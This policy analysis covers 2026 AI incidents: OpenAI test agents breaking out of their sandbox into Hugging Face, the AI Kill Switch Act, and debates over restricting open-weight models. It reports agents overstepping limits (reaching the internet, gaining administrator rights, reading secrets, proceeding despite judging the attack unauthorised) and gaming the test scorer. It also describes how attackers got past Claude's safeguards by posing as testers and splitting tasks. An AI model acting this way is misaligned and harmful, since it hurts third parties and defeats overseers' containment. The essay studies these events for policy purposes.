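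It is less clear that the change was important. According to Anthropic, CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which would mean there was little to repair. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim against CAISI's own account. The new classifier also addresses only one technique, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the broader cause remains.

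It is also uncertain whether the classifier led Lutnick to lift the order. Four members of the House had asked him on 18 June what criteria he would use, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). After he lifted it, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* did not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it had begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity, based partly on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. Such a scale might have shortened the argument in June, since the two sides had no agreed way to judge Amazon's finding.

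Any pressure from the order came from the shutdown. Restricting users by nationality added none, and it kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the models they were supposed to be fixing. An order to repair or withdraw Fable 5 would have applied just as much pressure. But no statute clearly gave the government the power to issue one, and an executive order of 2 June had made government reviews of new models voluntary. Amodei himself had argued that month for a legal power to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary use. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act later cited the episode.

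*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the argument that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first, using the tool available, and argue about the technical merits later. This is a reasonable defence of the first few days, when officials had a worrying report and little time to check it. It is weaker for the rest of the eighteen days, when they could have compared Fable 5 with the models they had not restricted.

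Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw for Reuters, that Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments.

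## The Hugging Face break-in and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Two days after OpenAI admitted what had happened, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and presented it as an answer to the break-in. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, but it exempts incidents that occur during testing, so it may not apply to the break-in. OpenAI could already stop its agents in July, but it did so late because it did not know until 20 July that they had attacked another company.

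### The break-in and the warnings before it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that guard its public products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, caused some of it.

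OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, while looking for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board that week (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

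Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents a day later.

Warnings had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant for installing software, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of the internal service. Investigators then found that somebody had gained administrator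 rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Most of this history relies on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks when staff were missing the warnings.

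### Three accounts of the cause

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) blamed OpenAI for disabling its own safeguards, misconfiguring its containment and exposing another company to harm with no outside oversight. Several security specialists agreed. Klonick quotes Dan Guido of Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research, who said that a company whose model escapes its sandbox is admitting that it built the sandbox wrong. Klonick also thought OpenAI had a reason to prefer a story about astonishingly capable models, because it was about to go public.

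Klonick was writing in July, and the August report partly supports this account. It revealed that staff had looked at the activity on 27 June and let the test continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had significant gaps in monitoring and governance. But Klonick's summary, that "someone left the door open", is too simple, because the agents got out through flaws that the software's maker had not known about. OpenAI may still have been careless to rely on that software to hold models it was testing for exactly this skill, but that would be a different mistake from choosing a wrong setting.

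Researchers who worry about losing control of AI start from the fact that the agents tried to get out. No person told them to attack Hugging Face, and some of them recognised that they shouldn't. In excerpts published in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but stayed focused on the goal. A second hesitated for the same reason until another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A few refused to take part.

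The agents also kept going after they had what they needed, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they could cheat on any ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating. OpenAI found that many of them wrongly believed that a correct answer would not count without evidence of how they had reached it.

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, cited the incident when renewing a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* says that OpenAI knows it has a problem but wrongly believes it is "mostly prosaic". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted to know what "motives" lay behind such behaviour and how training had produced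 them.

OpenAI's own finding combines these two accounts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* sums it up as a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) as much as of security. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both habits grew during a training run used to develop the research model. In the test, those agents were then given tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On the security side, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the test, and the team that saw the message board in May did not tell the people who handled the July outage about it.

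Under the definition of a cause used here, weak containment and the models' behaviour both qualify. Better containment would have kept the agents in, and agents that gave up on an impossible task would not have tried to leave. People disagree about which matters more for preventing similar events. After the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. This finding supports those who blame the test conditions. But developers will keep testing models with the safeguards off, because that is how they learn what a model can do.

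The later disclosures don't settle the question either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The three companies may have built weak test environments, trained similar habits into their models, or both. OpenAI's joint account fits the evidence best, although it is convenient for OpenAI because it shifts some of the blame onto a research problem that nobody in the industry has solved.

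### What the bill would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Its drafters therefore cannot have designed it around the break-in.

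The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut it down altogether.

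Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. After determining that one has occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

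Lieu's office said the bill would preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures", but it requires a company to preserve a model's weights and activity records only after the secretary issues an order. A company that reports an incident and receives no order has no duty under the bill to keep its logs. The bill also provides that freedom-of-information laws do not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit.

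### Whether an escape from a test counts

The bill covers four kinds of incident. In the first, a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down. In the second, it hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

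The last description fits the July breach well, but all four kinds count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began inside such a test.

OpenAI could argue that the whole incident falls under the bill's exemption for testing, since the agents were working on ExploitGym tasks and went to Hugging Face for the answers. This argument would probably fail if the exemption covered only red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not a test environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Since red-teaming is structured testing with certain features,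 the "other" kind must lack at least one of them, which could be the controlled environment.

The exemption's purpose supports the narrower reading. Developers provoke models into misbehaving so that they can fix them, and having to report every instance of misbehavior they provoked would overwhelm Homeland Security and discourage testing. Neither concern applies once a model has broken into a third party's servers, and a court might well agree. But the company itself would have to decide within 15 days whether to report, and the wording gives it a plausible argument for not reporting.

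It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the research model, which OpenAI offered to nobody. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as covering systems offered to third parties. In the bill's text, however, that condition is part of the definition of a covered company, and the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. A company that qualifies through its products may therefore have to be able to shut down its private models too. Another reading would apply the conditions to each model separately, but then every new product would be exempt in its first year because it had earned nothing the year before, and the sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that.

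Homeland Security could resolve this second doubt itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year. It has no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could narrow the testing exemption.

The bill more plausibly covers what happened in May, when agents were getting round internet restrictions during training, which does not clearly count as testing. If that was loss of control, and if the research model counts as a covered system, OpenAI would have had to report it by about the middle of June, almost a month before the break-in. Even if Homeland Security had done nothing with the report, preparing it might have made the team that had seen the message board explain the board to the people who later missed its significance.

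### Whether July lacked an off switch

OpenAI was able to stop its agents. It took the compromised service offline on 5 July, began halting ExploitGym on 19 July and blocked the test completely on 20 July. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop them, and a legal duty to maintain an off switch would not have changed that.

An order from Homeland Security would probably have come too late as well. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the 15-day limit would have given it until 4 August to report. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for three weeks, and OpenAI had shut the research model down.

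Better detection might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight and then judged their performance itself. Detection is also not enough if the people who receive a warning can carry on, as the alert of 27 June showed. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Kill Switch Act does not require such a pause. It requires a company to have a kill switch, but lets the company decide when to use it until Homeland Security issues an order.

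Still, OpenAI's shutdown process had flaws. On 19 July, staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but then found another version running on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt a whole class of tests quickly. A shutdown rule might have forced it to build them earlier, which would have limited the damage to OpenAI but not to Hugging Face.

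Klonick reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. Klonick argued that a kill switch suits the danger of an over-powerful machine, which is how OpenAI had described the event, but does nothing about a company that contains its models badly. Klonick also warned that Congress would find it hard to replace a poor mechanism later, and compared it to the cookie notices that persist on websites although they achieve little. Klonick wanted mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards for internal red-teaming, and liability for harm to third parties.

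The first item on that list is already in the bill. If Congress made the testing exemption end once a system affects anyone outside the test, the reporting duty would clearly apply to an event like July's. Changing the scope of the shutdown duty would not be enough, because that duty applies at a stage OpenAI reached only after the harm.

### The sponsors' reply

On the day the bill was introduced, Rep. Ted Lieu described it as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). His office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the June export-control order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it attributed to the models' advanced hacking abilities. It said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent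 incidents". The bill probably would not have allowed a shutdown order in the export-control case either, because merely having dangerous abilities is not one of its four kinds of covered incident.

The same announcement also referred to "any future incidents" in which a deployed model goes rogue. Two weeks later Rep. Ted Lieu relied on this second argument in a television interview, which his office summarised in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Lieu said that the bill would not slow companies down as they build their models, and that it was meant for completed models that turn out to carry a catastrophic risk. He compared it to crash-testing cars. On this view the testing exemption is deliberate, and the July incident was a warning about what a deployed model might do.

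A much better argument for the bill is that an agent running inside a bank or a power company could do far more harm than the Hugging Face break-in, in which the company lost some code and credentials. Stopping such an agent quickly might matter more than learning why it misbehaved. The events of July also gave some reason to doubt that an off switch will always work, because by 19 July agents had administrator access to part of the cloud infrastructure on which OpenAI ran its tests. A more capable group of agents might use such access to stay running. If so, a legal guarantee of shutdown would be valuable, but the bill would send inspectors to verify a shutdown only after an order, when it may be too late to discover that the switch does not work.

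The bill is a reasonable precaution against a worse event, but a poor response to the incident its sponsors cited. Some of its supporters seem to have recognized this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had both endorsed the bill, joined other groups in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards and for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

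### The other responses

The main alternative in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as requiring independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. It too was based on an existing proposal, a draft the pair released in June, but it comes closer to what Klonick wanted.

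Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called OpenAI's test and its failure to act on what it discovered "reckless" (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times).

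The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The table sets each response against the three accounts of the cause.

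| Response | If OpenAI contained and monitored badly | If the models pursued unintended goals | If both failed together | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Weak; the reporting duty may not reach tests | Can stop a model, but does not change its behaviour | Limits later damage and leaves both failures in place | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Good, if auditors inspect test environments | Evaluators might notice the behaviour | Could address both, but without binding safety standards | Introduced in July; Trahan outlined a revision in November |
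| Hawley–Murphy bill | Good; carelessness becomes expensive | Gives developers a reason to train safer models | Acts on both, through the fear of penalties | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October |
| California's lawsuit | Good, if the state proves its case | Weak; the claim concerns safeguards | Acts mainly on the security failure, at one company | Filed on 16 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Good; evaluators on site, plus liability | The strongest of the five, with tests and binding standards | Addresses both, but mostly after 18 months | Discussion draft |

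Liability has an advantage over the other approaches because it depends on the harm done to an outsider, regardless of whether the model was on sale or under test. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the main federal hacking statute applies to a company whose agent acted without human instruction. The Hawley–Murphy bill would settle that question. But a civil claim needs a victim who wants to sue, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the break-in by thanking OpenAI's team and calling the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing". Criminal penalties and lawsuits by states don't depend on whether the victim wants to sue.

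Bills that rely on evaluating models have a different weakness. The July agents escaped during an evaluation, so a law that only required more tests of hacking ability would create more opportunities to escape. Preventing a repeat would require rules on how securely companies run the tests. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could insist on this if its standards extend to test environments, and so could FRONTIER's auditors. Guidance might also help. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members proposed in September, would have the government's standards institute publish best practices for securing agents.

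All of this legislation is moving slowly. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add a regulator with power to block dangerous models, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

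Lieu still wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party will control. If the bill lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could rewrite the testing exemption then.

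## Restricting open-weight models after incidents with closed ones

Suppose an extortion gang buys access to a closed AI model, tells it that a hospital has hired the gang to test its security, and locks the hospital's patient records with the model's help. The legislature responds by banning anyone from publishing the weights of powerful models. Defenders of open models have warned of this kind of response since November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese spies had used its Claude Code tool. In July 2026 the US government discussed curbs on Chinese open-weight models in the same week that OpenAI's closed models turned out to have broken into Hugging Face. However, a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, set off that debate, not the break-in.

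### The ban against the three tests

The ban on open weights fails the prevention test because it would not have stopped the gang, which had an account with the provider and never had the model's weights. It also fails the coverage test because it applies only to developers who publish weights, and this developer keeps them private.

Restricting open-weight models leaves all the causes in place. The closed model still helps anyone who claims to be a security tester. Its provider still opens accounts without checking who its customers are, and still takes weeks to detect an attack. The hospital still runs the software that let the gang in.

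Most of what the ban removes is useful. The hospital could have run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers lose models whose internals they can examine, and the provider whose safeguards failed no longer has to compete with some of its cheapest rivals.

The ban does close one route for later attackers. If the provider repairs its safeguards, the gang may look for an open model instead, and the ban might keep it from getting one. This is the strongest connection between the ban and the attack, but the ban does not require the repair, and the gang has no reason to switch until the provider makes it.

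### The Claude Code espionage case

The gang's cover story comes from a real case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack.

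The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and later improved its classifiers. Claude had also hindered the attackers by exaggerating its results, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

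All the causes in this account lie with a closed model, the people misusing it or the targets' own security. The group did rely heavily on open-source software, but only on ordinary tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The case favours closed models on one point, because Anthropic could see the attack and cut it off, which nobody could have done if the group had run an open model on its own servers.

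After Anthropic published its findings, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open models, objected that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to stoke fear and win rules that would shut out open-source competitors (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

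LeCun had some reason to be suspicious, since outsiders cannot check Anthropic's private records. But in its report, Anthropic asked for stronger safeguards, better detection and more sharing of information about threats, and did not ask for limits on open models.

Washington did not impose any restrictions in response either. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says the biggest reaction there was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. A more damaging attack got even less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In both cases, the problem was that lawmakers did almost nothing, not that they regulated the wrong thing.

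### What set off the debate of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, coincidentally the same day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

The debate over restricting Chinese models began before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the incident. The day before the admission, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* that K3's success was reviving efforts within the administration to restrict Chinese models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, also names K3 as the trigger.

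The break-in may have added to the alarm. At first Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) allowed for either "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". Axios listed "fresh cybersecurity fears" among the reasons a ban was gaining support, along with the strength of Chinese models and the departure of officials who had opposed earlier restrictions. OpenAI's statement on 21 July ruled out an open-weight model as the attacker.

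Several of the proposals were about a year old when K3 opened a policy window for them. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on its *Entity List*, which names foreign organisations that American firms may need a licence to supply. Officials also considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies, rules on supply chains, and an executive order making American firms that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a month before K3 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

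On 22 July the government made a more specific complaint when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that he also accused the company of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table".

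Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models, and the dates make it hard to believe that K3 was distilled from Fable 5. Fable 5 had been publicly available for about three days in June and two weeks in July before K3 came out. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that even Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

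Officials' other suggestions included declaring a national emergency to restrict dealings in Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, sending warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and requiring disclosures. Just Security calls the use of export controls "puzzling", because an American company that downloads a Chinese model is importing it.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) objects that a ban on Chinese models would not have addressed the week's more worrying event, the break-in, because OpenAI's model ran on American chips in an American data centre. That is correct, and such a ban would fail all three tests as a response to the break-in. But Kratsios and Bessent justified action by citing alleged theft, not the break-in, so this was not a mismatch, and Chatham House's objection is really to Washington's priorities.

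### The Chinese model that helped Hugging Face

A ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of a tool it used to investigate the break-in. Its staff had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers and finished the analysis within hours, when it would usually take days. Running it themselves also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

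A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues from this episode that restricting open-weight models would leave defenders worse off, because sophisticated attackers will get capable models anyway. It exaggerates when it says that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, defused the danger. Hugging Face's ordinary monitoring, which also used AI, had spotted the intrusion, and the company credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis that followed. Hugging Face said the refusal was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

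Such a model would not have to be Chinese. Providers of closed models could also loosen the safeguards for defenders whose identity they have checked, as Anthropic did for the trusted partners who used Mythos 5. But a company under attack may not have time to apply. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. If so, a government restriction on American models helped push an American company towards a Chinese model while officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese models.

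### The case for restriction

The best argument for limits on open weights is that a developer cannot recall a published model or stop people from removing its safeguards. This argument does not depend on any past incident.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. Even though such an answer may not work as a recipe, a provider would want to block the question and investigate the account. An open model may have no provider to do either.

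Open models are also close behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with the closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals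 by asking again a few times.

If the gap stays this small, hacking abilities that a few companies controlled in June could be available for anyone to download by the following January. There is reason to doubt this, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the institute does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* also reports that a joint British and American evaluation found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models, despite its high general scores.

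Still, the argument about irreversibility is strong. A legislature can reasonably wait for evidence of harm from a closed model, because the developer can take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The developer of an open model cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, even if the first evidence of harm is a disaster.

Finding a restriction that works is the harder problem. An American ban on releasing weights would bind American developers, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese. Banning American businesses from using those models would do even less to prevent misuse. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July, opposed such a ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

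MacCarthy replies that a ban could still reach the services criminals rely on, because they have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers, and US law covers the largest companies in both businesses. This argument works well for very large models like K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs hardware that few criminals own. It is much weaker for small models that run on a laptop, or for foreign governments with their own data centres. A ban may also be unconstitutional if weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they do, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

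### Foresight and pretext

Governments may regulate a danger before it has hurt anyone, even if an incident of another kind may have drawn their attention to it. After the hospital attack, a minister might say that the gang used a closed model, but that tests suggest anyone will be able to download an equally capable one within seven months. The minister might then propose limiting the release of models above a measured level of ability, and separately order the provider to check its customers. This would be foresight, because the minister does not claim that the limit would have stopped the gang. The argument for the limit rests on the tests and would be just as strong if the attack had never happened.

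Another minister might ban all open weights "so that this never happens again", with no evidence except the attack, and demand nothing of the provider. This minister is using the attack as a pretext. The two laws could share some clauses, so the text alone may not show which kind of law it is. It helps to ask what remains of the sponsors' case without the incident, and whether anybody is dealing with what went wrong. Critics put similar questions to officials who wanted access to encrypted messages after the Paris attacks of 2015.

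The sponsors' motives are a less useful guide, because nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models could benefit from tougher scrutiny of open ones, and reports David Sacks's warning of regulatory capture. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies suggested a ban every three to five months.

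The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both publicly opposed a ban. OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights, along with many other firms, while Anthropic did not sign but published Amodei's post. The letter's supporters had interests of their own. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other firms' models, want cheap ones. A self-interested argument can still be correct, so it is better to judge this one on the evidence.

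I don't think the July proposals used the break-in as a pretext, because officials had a separate grievance against Moonshot. But a ban on Chinese models would have been shortsighted. Criminals can strip the safeguards from American open models too. As for theft, the International Center for Law & Economics observes that the alleged wrongdoing consisted of fraudulent access to Fable and smuggled chips. A ban might have discouraged both by shrinking Moonshot's market, but it would also have hurt American users who had done nothing wrong.

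### What Washington decided

The administration's first general policy after the debate was lenient towards open models. On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for testing new models before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Developers of closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities submit them voluntarily, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), though an open model that makes a breakthrough may have to undergo review later. MacCarthy thinks the exemption goes too far and attributes it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology firms.

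The Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems, including other companies' software built on them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order dates from late July but became public on 19 October. The stated reason was that sensitive data might reach China. That concern is reasonable for DeepSeek's own online service but much weaker for a copy of the model running on an agency's own servers. There was no public evidence that any agency had been using DeepSeek.

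Two proposals in Congress would extend such limits. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and models substantially derived from them. In mid-October both were still proposals, and the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation or banned commercial use of Chinese open models.

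Other measures more directly addressed what officials had accused Moonshot of. In October Anthropic introduced defences against distillation, which it says cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reports that the limits may delay Z.ai's next model until 2027 and double the wait for Moonshot's to a year or more.

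The table compares the measures by their likely effect on distillation and on the misuse of open models. None of the measures addresses what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

| Measure | Effect on distillation of American models | Effect on misuse of open models | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial use of Chinese models | Indirect; a smaller market for the results | Little; criminals can ignore it | Not adopted |
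| Entity List | Some deterrent; could cut off American suppliers | Little; existing copies remain | No listing over distillation by mid-October |
| DeepSeek order | None | None outside the agencies | In force |
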